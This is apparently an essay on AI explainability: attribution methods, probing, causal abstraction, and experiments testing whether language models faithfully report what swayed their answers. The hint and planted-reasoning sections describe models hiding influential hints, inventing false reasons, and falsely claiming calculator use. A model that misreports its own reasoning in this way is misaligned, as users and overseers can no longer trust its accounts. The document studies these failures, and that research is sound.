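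Suppose two systems score applicants by income alone, and both give 0 points for no income and 10 points for £40,000. In the first, the score rises steadily with income. In the second, it rises to 15 points at £30,000 and then falls. With no income as the reference, any method that satisfies completeness must credit an income of £40,000 with 10 points in both systems. But a small rise in income would raise the applicant's score in the first system and lower it in the second, and she cannot tell from the 10 points which system scored her.

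The theorem means that the scores alone cannot guarantee an answer to a question like hers, though it doesn't imply that these methods always mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. Here, rerunning the system with a slightly higher income would be enough.

Shapley values can also be the same for systems that behave differently. Suppose three systems assess two favourable features and output 0 for applicants who have neither. The first approves only applicants with both, the second approves applicants with either, and the third gives half a point for each feature. For an applicant with both features, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 in all three systems. If she lost one feature, the first would refuse her, the second would still approve her, and the third would give her half a point.

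In a talk that Jessica Hullman describes on a statistics blog, the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg reported that ordinary Shapley values describe a model fully only if each feature contributes separately. An extended version, which also scores groups of features, can describe other models fully if it covers the largest groups that interact. A large neural network may have far too many such groups for anyone to read, so these methods offer the firmest guarantees for simple models, which need explaining least.

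### Varying with the system and still being wrong

Suppose a heat map passes every scrambling test, and someone reverses all its signs. The reversed map changes exactly when the original does, and by the same amount, so it passes every test too. But if the original was right, the reversed map shows the stripes that made a network answer "zebra" as evidence against that answer. The reversed map still carries as much information about the network as the original, just as the screen with eight mixed-up notices still carried three bits.

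A faithful explanation has to pass a dependence test, but passing one is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. To tell the original map from the reversed one, we would have to cover the stripes and see whether the zebra score falls or rises.

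## Whether a language model's account of itself depends on what it did

Covering a zebra's stripes is a way to check an explanation computed by a separate program. With a language model, it is quicker to ask the model itself for an explanation. It will answer in fluent sentences, and the answer comes from the system it describes.

An account guarantees very little just by coming from the model, because everything a model writes depends on the model somehow. If the model would have written the same account after reaching its answer in another way, the account is no better than the navigation system's stock notice.

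### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's explanation of its output never depends on the process that produced that output. The model generates the explanation as it generated the output, by predicting one piece of text after another. It does not inspect the training data, internal values or activity that produced the output. Sarkar reasons that if the model has no access to these, its explanation cannot reflect them, accurately or otherwise. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they seem to explain. He contrasts them with the results of LIME and SHAP, which come from examining the model.

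Sarkar's example of the danger is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases contained it. The lawyer made the mistake Sarkar has in mind by using a second output to confirm the first, although the reply was a claim about databases and not about ChatGPT's own workings.

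Sarkar's conclusion depends on the "if". When a language model writes a word, it can normally use the internal activity it computed for earlier words in the conversation, including the words of O. So some of what led to O is still available when the model writes E. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses it. Sarkar cites several experiments in which models failed to explain their own output, and one in which their explanations did about as well as LIME's.

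He also thinks exoplanations can be useful. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula usually wants to know what the formula does, not how the model came up with it. The model can explain the formula, and the user can try it out.

### A false statement, an omission and a lucky truth

Suppose the prompt for a chemistry question mentions that a professor favours answer B. The model answers B, but would have answered C without that remark. Its account of the answer could go wrong in any of these ways.

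| What the model writes | What is wrong with it | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor's opinion made no difference" | It is false | Remove the opinion and see whether the answer changes |
| Some chemical facts that it did use, and nothing about the professor | It omits what tipped the answer from C to B | Remove the opinion, then look for any mention of it in the account |
| "I followed the professor", which it writes whenever a prompt contains an opinion | It is true, but only by luck | Ask again in cases where the opinion made no difference |

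Omissions are often harmless, but this one would mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose B over C.

### Experiments with hints

The usual way to catch false statements and omissions is to put something in the prompt that changes the answer and see whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The models' answers followed these features, but their chains of thought did not mention them. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, so unlike Sarkar's E it can help cause the answer, though it can still leave out other causes.

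In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported a larger test in "Reasoning models don't always say what they think". Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the answer. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

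Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. The main results exclude the sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and so gave the models no text to mention. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint. By its count, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

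The rates also varied with the kind of hint and the counting method. The last column comes from a second method, which searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint was | Cases | Acknowledged, by the judge's count | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer the model had supposedly given before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
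| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expected | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from a break-in to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two figures for the professor's opinion probably differ so much because a model can mention an opinion without admitting its influence. It might note what the professor thinks, claim to work out the answer independently and then give the professor's answer. A search for phrases counts that as an acknowledgement. The judge's question is closer to what a faithful explanation requires, but Young did not check either method against human readers.

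DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies. The rate of acknowledgement therefore depends on the hints and how acknowledgements are counted, so we can't treat it as a fixed property of a model.

Some of the missing acknowledgements may not be failures. Young tried each hint 5,976 times, and the supposed earlier answer changed the model's answer in 11% of those trials. Almost any extra sentence might change a few answers. Suppose an irrelevant sentence would have changed 6% of them, spread evenly over the three other options. About 120 of the 650 switches would then have landed on the hinted answer by chance, and the models would have been right not to mention the hint. Excluding those cases would raise the acknowledgement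 rate from 35.5% to about 43%. Rerunning every question with an irrelevant sentence would measure this effect.

Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately. About 87.5% of the chains contained words that referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this to show that models suppress what they have recognized. But the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. The gap still matters to users who see only the final answer.

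### Asking about reasoning that someone else planted

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models directly what had caused an answer. They began with requests whose answers nearly always include a certain item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then started the model's chain of thought with a sentence giving a reason to leave Einstein out, written as if it were the model's own. Some reasons were absurd, such as a hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

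Across 50 requests and three models, the expected item appeared in over 99% of the lists without the planted sentences and in between 7% and 44% with them, depending on the model and the kind of reason. This shows that a chain of thought can influence an answer.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had not mentioned the item. The models disclosed an absurd reason in 1% to 18% of cases and a plausible one in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they tended to offer an unrelated reason, such as having prioritized scientists who worked mostly in the twentieth century. This is worse than an omission, because it gives a false reason.

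The follow-up questions seem to have included cases where the item was still on the list, with nothing to disclose. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item in 44% of the lists despite a plausible reason to drop it. Its disclosure rate of 35% could be as high as 63% if we count only the lists that left the item out. When the reason was absurd, the same correction raises its rate only from 5% to 7%.

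At least one of the candid replies mentioned a private reasoning section that the user could not see. So the models could apparently reread the planted sentence, and needed only to report it. Their failure to do so is a strong reason not to rely on a model's answer to "why?", even when its chain of thought contains the correct answer.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In these experiments the researchers knew the cause because they had supplied it. Checking a model's account of its internal steps is harder, but researchers have done so for a simple sum in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which patterns of internal activity led to which others as the model worked out 36 + 59.

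The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave something near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, like a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got this result, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is a valid way to show that the answer is 95, and it is partly accurate about the model, which did combine the 6 with the 9. But the trace showed that the model made an estimate instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

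The likely reason is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its internal values until its sums were correct, whatever method it used. It learned to explain sums by imitating text from people who had learned to carry at school. Nothing in this training required the explanation to match the method. A model that did carry the 1 would presumably write the same explanation, which would be true only by luck.

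This is a single sum, and the trace covers only part of the model's activity. The model may also have taken the question as a request to show how anyone could get 95. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a study of three other language models by Kantamneni and Tegmark, makes it less surprising that the model does not add as schoolchildren do. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that those models represent numbers as points along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring, and propose that they add two numbers by combining their positions on it. This finding does not cover what models say when asked how they add.

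A model's written reasoning can also match its internal computation. In the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one problem required the square root of 0.64, and the model found it from the square root of 64, as it had written. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, and the model wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. A reader with only the text might catch the false claim about the calculator, but could not have caught the one about carrying the 1.

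### Planting a concept and asking for a report

Researchers can show that a model can sometimes report on its own activity only by changing that activity and seeing whether the report changes with it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. He recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to answer a request to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that stood for dust. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during a different conversation, in which he told the model that he might plant a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

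Lindsey required a model's report about itself to be accurate and grounded, meaning that it depends on the internal state it describes. In his example, a model correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, but may say so only because training taught it the phrase. In that case, the report is accurate but not grounded. He also required that the model not infer its state from its own earlier output, so he counted a success only if the model reported a planted thought before using the word for it.

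The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey planted the pattern at the most effective strength and place. In 100 trials without a planted pattern, it never claimed to notice one. Planting patterns also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the patterns had not simply made it more agreeable. In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean" planted, the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

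Explaining the set-up to the model mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the planted concept. He adds that details in the successful reports, such as how a thought "felt", may be invented, because the experiment confirms only that the model noticed something and named it correctly.

How far we can believe a positive report depends on how often there is something to report. A model that raised false alarms 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 100 trials, so we can't rule out a rate of 3%. Suppose the rate is 3% and researchers plant a thought in half of all trials, as they do in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The model detects 20% of planted thoughts, so a positive report would be right 87% of the time (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) ≈ 0.87). If they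 planted a thought in only one trial in a hundred, a positive report would be right about 6% of the time. A negative report is weak evidence in either case, because the model misses 80% of planted thoughts.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally said it had written the word by accident. But if he had also planted the pattern for bread in its internal activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its later account therefore depended on earlier internal activity and not only on the text. Sarkar's argument assumed this could not happen. The experiment also shows how to mislead the model about itself, since it had not intended to write "bread" until Lindsey interfered.

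### Training models to describe themselves

If models explain badly because nothing in their training rewards accuracy about themselves, different training might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with the model Qwen3-8B. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint, then reran each question without the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

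The trained copy was exactly right in 83.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% for the model before this training. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1% after the same training. The hint made a difference in about half of the questions, so a copy that always reported that it did would have scored badly. Young's experiment, however, counts only cases where the hint was influential. A model that always reported that the hint made a difference would score 100% there, even though its reports would carry no information about when the hint had mattered.

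Li and colleagues take the copy's advantage over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. For hints, a simpler explanation is that the copy could predict how Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. It would then predict correctly without inspecting how the answer came about.

The result of a different task is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues replaced part of Qwen's internal activity with activity from another sentence and trained the copy to predict the effect on the output. The copy was exactly right in 64.0% of cases, against 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for the untrained model. Its advantage over Llama is smaller here, and more than a third of its predictions were wrong. Li and colleagues say that such reports must always be checked with more rigorous methods when much is at stake.

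### Which internal activity reaches the report

Models can apparently report a planted thought about dust but not how they add numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, suggests why. It describes a way of finding, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that tends to make the model say that word now or later. These patterns make up a small part of the model's activity. When the researchers split the full pattern for a concept, the part built from these word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of its variation.

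Reports depended mostly on that small part. The researchers asked a model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the small part of one concept's pattern for another's, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder had this effect in only 5%.

The model also reasons with these patterns. When it was given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, its pattern for "spider" was active, although the word was not in the text. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. If the model had said it was thinking of a spider, it would have described a step that affected its answer.

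Other processes bypass these patterns. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Its report depended on an internal state, but not on the one that kept its writing in Spanish. A model's account can therefore depend on its internal state and still be wrong about what produced its behaviour.

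Line length showed a similar split. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, yet no patterns for numbers were active. They appeared when someone asked how long the lines were. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the way people's brains constantly adjust their posture without their awareness. Addition may also be automatic. If so, the model would have had no trace of its method to report and would have described the schoolbook method instead. Nobody has yet shown this for 36 + 59, and the method for finding the patterns is approximate. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that are single units in the model's vocabulary.

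### How accurate is accurate enough

No single rate of accurate reports would justify trust, because people rely on reports in different ways. Someone who acts on admissions, such as an engineer looking for faults, mainly needs false ones to be rare. She may not mind a low rate of disclosure, since every true admission gives her something to fix. But disclosure must be nearly complete for someone who takes silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

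The table shows how often silence would mislead at three of the rates Young found: the lowest for any model, the overall rate and the highest. It assumes that models never say a hint influenced them when it made no difference.

| Disclosure rate | Silent answers that hide an influence, if hints sway 30% of answers | If hints sway 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 39.7% | 20.5% | 1.8% |
| 69.7% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
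| 89.9% | 4.1% | 0.3% |

Suppose we want fewer than 1% of the answers that mention no hint to have been swayed by one. If hints sway 30% of all answers, the model has to disclose the hint in nearly 98% of the swayed answers. If hints sway 3%, disclosing it in 68% of them is enough. So we can learn little from a disclosure rate until we know how often hints sway answers, which we can find out only by rerunning the system without the hints.

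A rate also applies only to the kind of influence tested. The same models that usually acknowledged a stolen answer key were much less likely to acknowledge an earlier answer attributed to them. A lender that wants to rely on a model's accounts of its loan decisions would have to vary the things that might sway those decisions, including the applicant's race and gender, and compare the accounts with the results. The test would have to include cases where these made no difference, so that a model could not pass by always reporting an influence. The lender would also have to repeat the test after any further training, since training can make a model exploit something more often without making its accounts any more likely to mention it.

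Making the answer depend on the account sometimes avoids the problem. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short computer program, and a computer then runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the computer got the answer, but not of why the model wrote that program. The method works only for questions that can be written as programs.

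A lender can also directly check a model's account of why it refused an applicant. If the model writes that it refused her because of her debts, the lender can lower the debts in her application and run the decision again. If the model still refuses her, lower debts alone would not have got her the loan.

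## Whether information found inside a system is information it uses

Rerunning a refused loan application with lower debts shows whether the debts affected the decision, but not what happened inside the system. Some explanations also make claims about this internal process. For example, researchers might report that a network represents an applicant as heavily indebted and that this representation leads to the refusal.

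In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network gives her a credit score of 550. The bank lets her watch the calculation. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number means about her. The bank replies that no single point in the network means anything, and that only the whole network assesses her. If the bank is right, any explanation that mentions what the network represented at intermediate steps must be mistaken.

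Engineers often call any internal activity of a network a representation, and in that sense the number 13,483 automatically counts as one. The researchers' claim about debts is stronger because they say the activity has a particular content and plays a role in the refusal, and they could be wrong about either.

### Reading a property from internal activity

Probing is a popular way to look for information inside a system. As the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes it, researchers run a trained model on many inputs, record the activity at some point inside it, and train a second program, the probe, to predict a property of each input from that activity. For a language model, the property might be whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the activity carries information about the property.

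A probe's errors even tell us how much information there must be. Let Z be the property and h the activity. Their mutual information, in Shannon's sense, is H(Z) − H(Z | h). We can score a probe by its cross-entropy loss, which averages −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. On average this loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about number. A probe that fails does not show that the information is missing, because a different probe might find it.

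An accurate probe at some layer of a model shows only that the information is available there, not that the model uses it. Researchers who compared probes at different layers of BERT, an early language model, argued for a stronger conclusion, that BERT processes the surface features of a sentence first, then its grammar and then its meaning. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes an assumption behind much of the work with probes, that a model represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict it.

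Suppose a lender's network turns each application into two internal values: a, which is 1 for low debts and −1 for high debts, and b, which is 3 for home owners and −3 for renters. The network approves an applicant if a is above zero, and nothing later in the network uses b. A probe can read home ownership from b perfectly, but it would be false to say that the network refused an applicant because it represented them as a renter. If everyone with low debts in the lender's records also owns a home, a probe trained on those records could even read home ownership from a when the network was never given information about home ownership.

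### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, begins with an invented case in which BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To make such claims testable, Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activity represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition.

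A successful probe meets the first criterion. To test the second, researchers have to remove the information from the activity and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99% and "are" at 1%. If it was using the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities close to 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, its output might be worse, but this would not show that it had been using the subject's number.

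The test can mislead in both directions. The same activity usually carries information about many properties, so trying to remove information about grammatical number might also destroy information about sentence structure. The model could then give "is" and "are" similar probabilities because it no longer had the information about which noun was the subject. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions after the change as before. Nobody can train a probe for every property, so she suggests comparing the side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

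The opposite mistake is to remove the information only in the form that one probe can detect. The rest of the network may still use it in another form, so its output may not change. Harding proposes removing the information for every probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the network. Which probes qualify is an open problem, but she suggests preferring simple ones, such as linear probes.

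To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct the activity instead of removing information from it. In the "waltzes" example, they would alter the activity until the probes classified the word as a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the activity had misrepresented the word. If not, the suggested explanation is wrong about that part of the network. A probe alone could not distinguish these cases, because it would classify the word as a verb whether or not the mistake had any effect.

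Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts criteria similar to the first two but rejects the third. Harding wanted misrepresentation to explain a system's failures, but Yetman argues that it cannot do so by itself. A driver who keeps to the highways can get around Toronto with a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, while a driver with an accurate map will reliably go the wrong way if she lines up its compass backwards.

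These cases show that success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy, but not that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong. The first map is wrong about the side streets even if nobody drives there. Yetman also points out that only truths can be known, so knowledge cannot misrepresent, although it is surely a kind of representation. One could answer that the belief involved might have been false, in which case it would not have been knowledge.

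### Matching an algorithm to a network

Harding's tests deal with one property at a time. A fuller explanation would describe the steps by which a network gets from its input to its answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say what it takes for such a description to be true. A simple algorithm describes a network if an intervention on a step of the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. They call this relation causal abstraction. In symbols,

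τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention and apply it to the algorithm.

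The main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether both pairs match or both don't. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because both pairs match, and also for two different shapes and two different faces, because neither pair does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it.

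A circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, can do it in two steps. The comparison B₁ returns 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same and 0 if they differ, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are the same. The table shows what happens when all four inputs are 1.

| | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit runs normally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| We set B₂ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

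In the second row, B₂ has the value that stands for "different", although A₃ and A₄ are the same. B₂ misrepresents its inputs, which leads to the wrong output. It therefore meets all three of Harding's criteria. According to Geiger and colleagues, B₂ gets its content from its place in the circuit, given what the inputs and output represent.

We could not learn from the outputs alone that a network works like this. With only ones and zeros as inputs, C is 1 whenever an even number of them are 1, so a circuit that compared the first input with the third and the second with the fourth would give the same answer in all 16 cases.

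We can tell the two circuits apart by copying a state from one run of the network into another. Suppose we think a group of neurons holds the second comparison. We run the network on 0,1,0,0, record the state of those neurons, and copy it into a run on 1,1,1,1. If the neurons compare the third input with the fourth, which are the same in 0,1,0,0, the output should stay at 1. If they compare the second with the fourth, which differ, the output should change to 0. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score an algorithm by how often it predicts the network's output after the intervention.

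Trained networks rarely keep each step of an algorithm in its own group of neurons. When Geiger and colleagues tested a network that had learned the task, they found no groups of neurons that matched the circuit. They found a match after rotating the network's activity, which means measuring it along new axes that each mix several neurons. A mapping between a network and an algorithm can therefore be part of the explanation, and what we conclude depends heavily on which mappings we allow.

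### Whose mistake is it?

Suppose a network gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 inputs but outputs 1 instead of 0 for 0,0,1,0. Researchers find that on this input the network is in the state it is normally in when the second pair of digits matches. It seems natural to say that the network has misrepresented the third and fourth digits as the same.

But a messier algorithm describes this network exactly, which the circuit does not. In that algorithm, the second comparison returns 1 either when the third and fourth inputs match or when the inputs are 0,0,1,0, so the state is correct. This is the disjunction problem again, with "the same, or this one exception" in place of "accident or roadworks". Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can call the state an error only if we prefer a less exact description of the network.

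Further transplants won't settle which description is correct. Suppose we replace the suspect state with one from an input whose third and fourth values differ, and the output changes to 0. This would show that the error arose in the second comparison and not in the first, which would also have produced the wrong answer if it had returned 0. But the output would change in the same way under the messier algorithm, because both descriptions can place the exception in the second comparison.

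Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the simple circuit. The network may be part of a larger system that treats the network's answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. Simple algorithms may also be more useful for predicting what a network will do next. A description can be useful even if it leaves something out, as the ideal gas law does.

A further reason is that someone built or trained the network to determine whether the two pairs are alike. By that standard, its answer to 0,0,1,0 is wrong, whichever algorithm fits the network best. Harding relies on the same idea when she judges outputs by how well they serve a task.

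The preference for simplicity has limits, however. Suppose the network also treats 1 and 0 as matching whenever they come third and fourth. It then fails on four of the 16 inputs, and the failures follow a rule, which makes it doubtful that the state ever represented sameness.

### Mappings that can fit anything

Philosophers have worried since the 1980s that it is too easy to match a physical system with a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost everything computes almost everything if any pairing of physical states with computational states is enough. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the causal relations between the states to match too, as causal abstraction does.

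*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is not enough. If we allow any reversible mapping, however complicated, every algorithm for a task describes every network that performs it, provided a few conditions hold. It must be possible to list the inputs, even if the list is endless. No layer of the network may lose information about the input, and each layer must be able to lead to every output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

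Roughly, the result holds because each input puts the network in a different state. An unrestricted mapping can identify the input from that state and work out what the algorithm would do. After a transplant, it can substitute whatever state makes the network give the required answer. The mapping itself computes the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than its ability to produce each answer.

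Sutter and colleagues then looked for such mappings in practice. They trained a small network on a version of the task with two pairs, and tested it using both rotations and flexible mappings made from a second, reversible neural network. With rotations, the two-step algorithm fitted the early layers well and the last layer much worse, which might suggest that the network makes the comparisons early. With flexible mappings, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so there was no longer any apparent evidence about where the comparisons happen. The flexible mappings even scored over 80% on an untrained network with random values.

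Their other experiment used language models from a family called Pythia. The models read, for instance, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and had to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm under test determines whether the giver was introduced first or second, then names the other person. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million adjustable values, had learned the task. But with flexible mappings, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly.

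The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. With the most flexible mapping, the algorithm fit almost perfectly from the start, before the model could do the task at all. With rotations, the fit became nearly perfect only once training was complete, and it improved roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues see why someone might take this as support for using rotations, but they admit they cannot justify the intuition formally.

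Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. If we allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, we may miss information that a network stores in another way. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use the overall size of their activity, not its direction, to record a symbol's position. They know of no such case in a large language model, although Sutter and colleagues count the helix on which some models seem to place numbers as evidence of one. If we allow any mapping, we learn nothing from a perfect fit. Researchers who used probes never settled a similar argument about whether a powerful probe finds a property in the activity or learns to work it out.

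### Replies to the triviality result

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that, in a minimal sense, every network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task, because the mapping would let us control the network through the algorithm. But they deny that all such matches are explanatory. Researchers nearly always want to know what a system will do in cases they have not seen, and a contrived mapping does not help them predict that.

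In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a circuit works out the answer from all four inputs in a single step and copies it to the output. It also compares the first two inputs, but nothing uses the result. With a suitable mapping, this circuit counts as implementing the two-step algorithm in the minimal sense, although it never compares the third input with the fourth. To set the supposed first comparison to 0, we have to rewrite the step that produces the answer. Many people would deny that the circuit follows the algorithm at all, and Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about what makes a good explanation.

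They also report that Sutter and colleagues found the required mappings strikingly hard to learn, but this is true of only one of the algorithms. That algorithm copies the first input before doing everything else, and it never scored much above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment with names supports their reply better. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on names that were not in its training data, it scored low. The mapping had apparently learned something about particular names rather than how the model handles givers and receivers in general.

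There is some evidence that better mappings help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used linear mappings to locate the steps of an algorithm in a language model. Locating these steps helped them predict whether the model would still succeed when an incidental detail of the task changed, for example when a question about whether a price lies between two numbers gave the price in Turkish lira.

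Yetman argues that language models have representations because they succeed in new cases. One model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. Researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of its training, yet 99.98% of its moves were legal when they tested it on the full range. A table of memorized positions could hardly do this. The model therefore probably represents something about the game, but finding out what it represents requires interventions.

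According to *Parasite Features* (2026), the problem remains even when only linear mappings are allowed. The paper describes a language model with an extra neuron that affects nothing. A rotation can combine this neuron with the activity that makes a verb singular or plural, and the subject's gender then seems to control the verb.

The lender's two internal values show how this can happen. The network approves applicants if a is above zero, and b, which records home ownership, is idle. Suppose we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that in effect we describe each applicant by the sum a + b and the difference a − b. An owner with low debts has a = 1 and b = 3, so her sum is 4 and her difference is −2. A renter with low debts has a = 1 and b = −3, so his sum is −2. We now put his sum into her run and keep her difference. Half of the sum plus the difference gives the new value of a:

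a = ½(−2 − 2) = −2

The network refuses her. The only change is that a value which reliably separates owners from renters now comes from a renter. Transplanting this value from a renter to an owner always leads to a refusal, and transplanting it from an owner to a renter always leads to an approval, whatever the applicants' debts. Someone who looked only at these results would conclude that the network decides by home ownership.

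Two further checks would expose the mistake. The first is to change only the home ownership on an application form, which leaves the decision the same. The second is to compare the transplanted value of a with the values that real applicants produce. The transplant set a to −2, but every real applicant produces 1 or −1, so the transplant put the network into a state it never reaches in use.

Two other papers also limit what a match can show. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without showing where in the network each step is represented. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several mappings can exist between the same network and the same algorithm. Its definition of a representation allows only linear mappings that cannot magnify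 what they read, which makes it harder to make a faint trace look important.

### Making a claim that could fail

Suppose researchers claim that a lender's network represents whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of her income, and that it refuses her a loan if they do. What the researchers commit to beforehand determines whether any experiment could prove them wrong.

Researchers have to choose the kind of mapping before they see the scores, because they can make the algorithm fit by adding enough flexibility to the mapping. They should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. A score of 95% is poor evidence if the copy scores 80%, but much better evidence if the copy scores no better than chance.

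Transplants should leave the network in states that real applications produce, and they should have the same effect as changing the debts on the form. The researchers also need to test the mapping on applicants unlike the ones they used to find it, such as people whose debts are in another currency, because a mapping that overfits the original applicants will probably fail on these.

Finally, the researchers have to keep the 40% rule as the content of the state. Suppose an applicant with debts in lira owes 60% of her income, and the network enters the state for low debts and approves her. On the original claim, the network has misrepresented her debts, and transplanting the state from an applicant with high debts should lead to a refusal. If the researchers instead revise the content to "above 40%, except for debts in lira", they protect their explanation from this case, and could protect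 it from any other in the same way.

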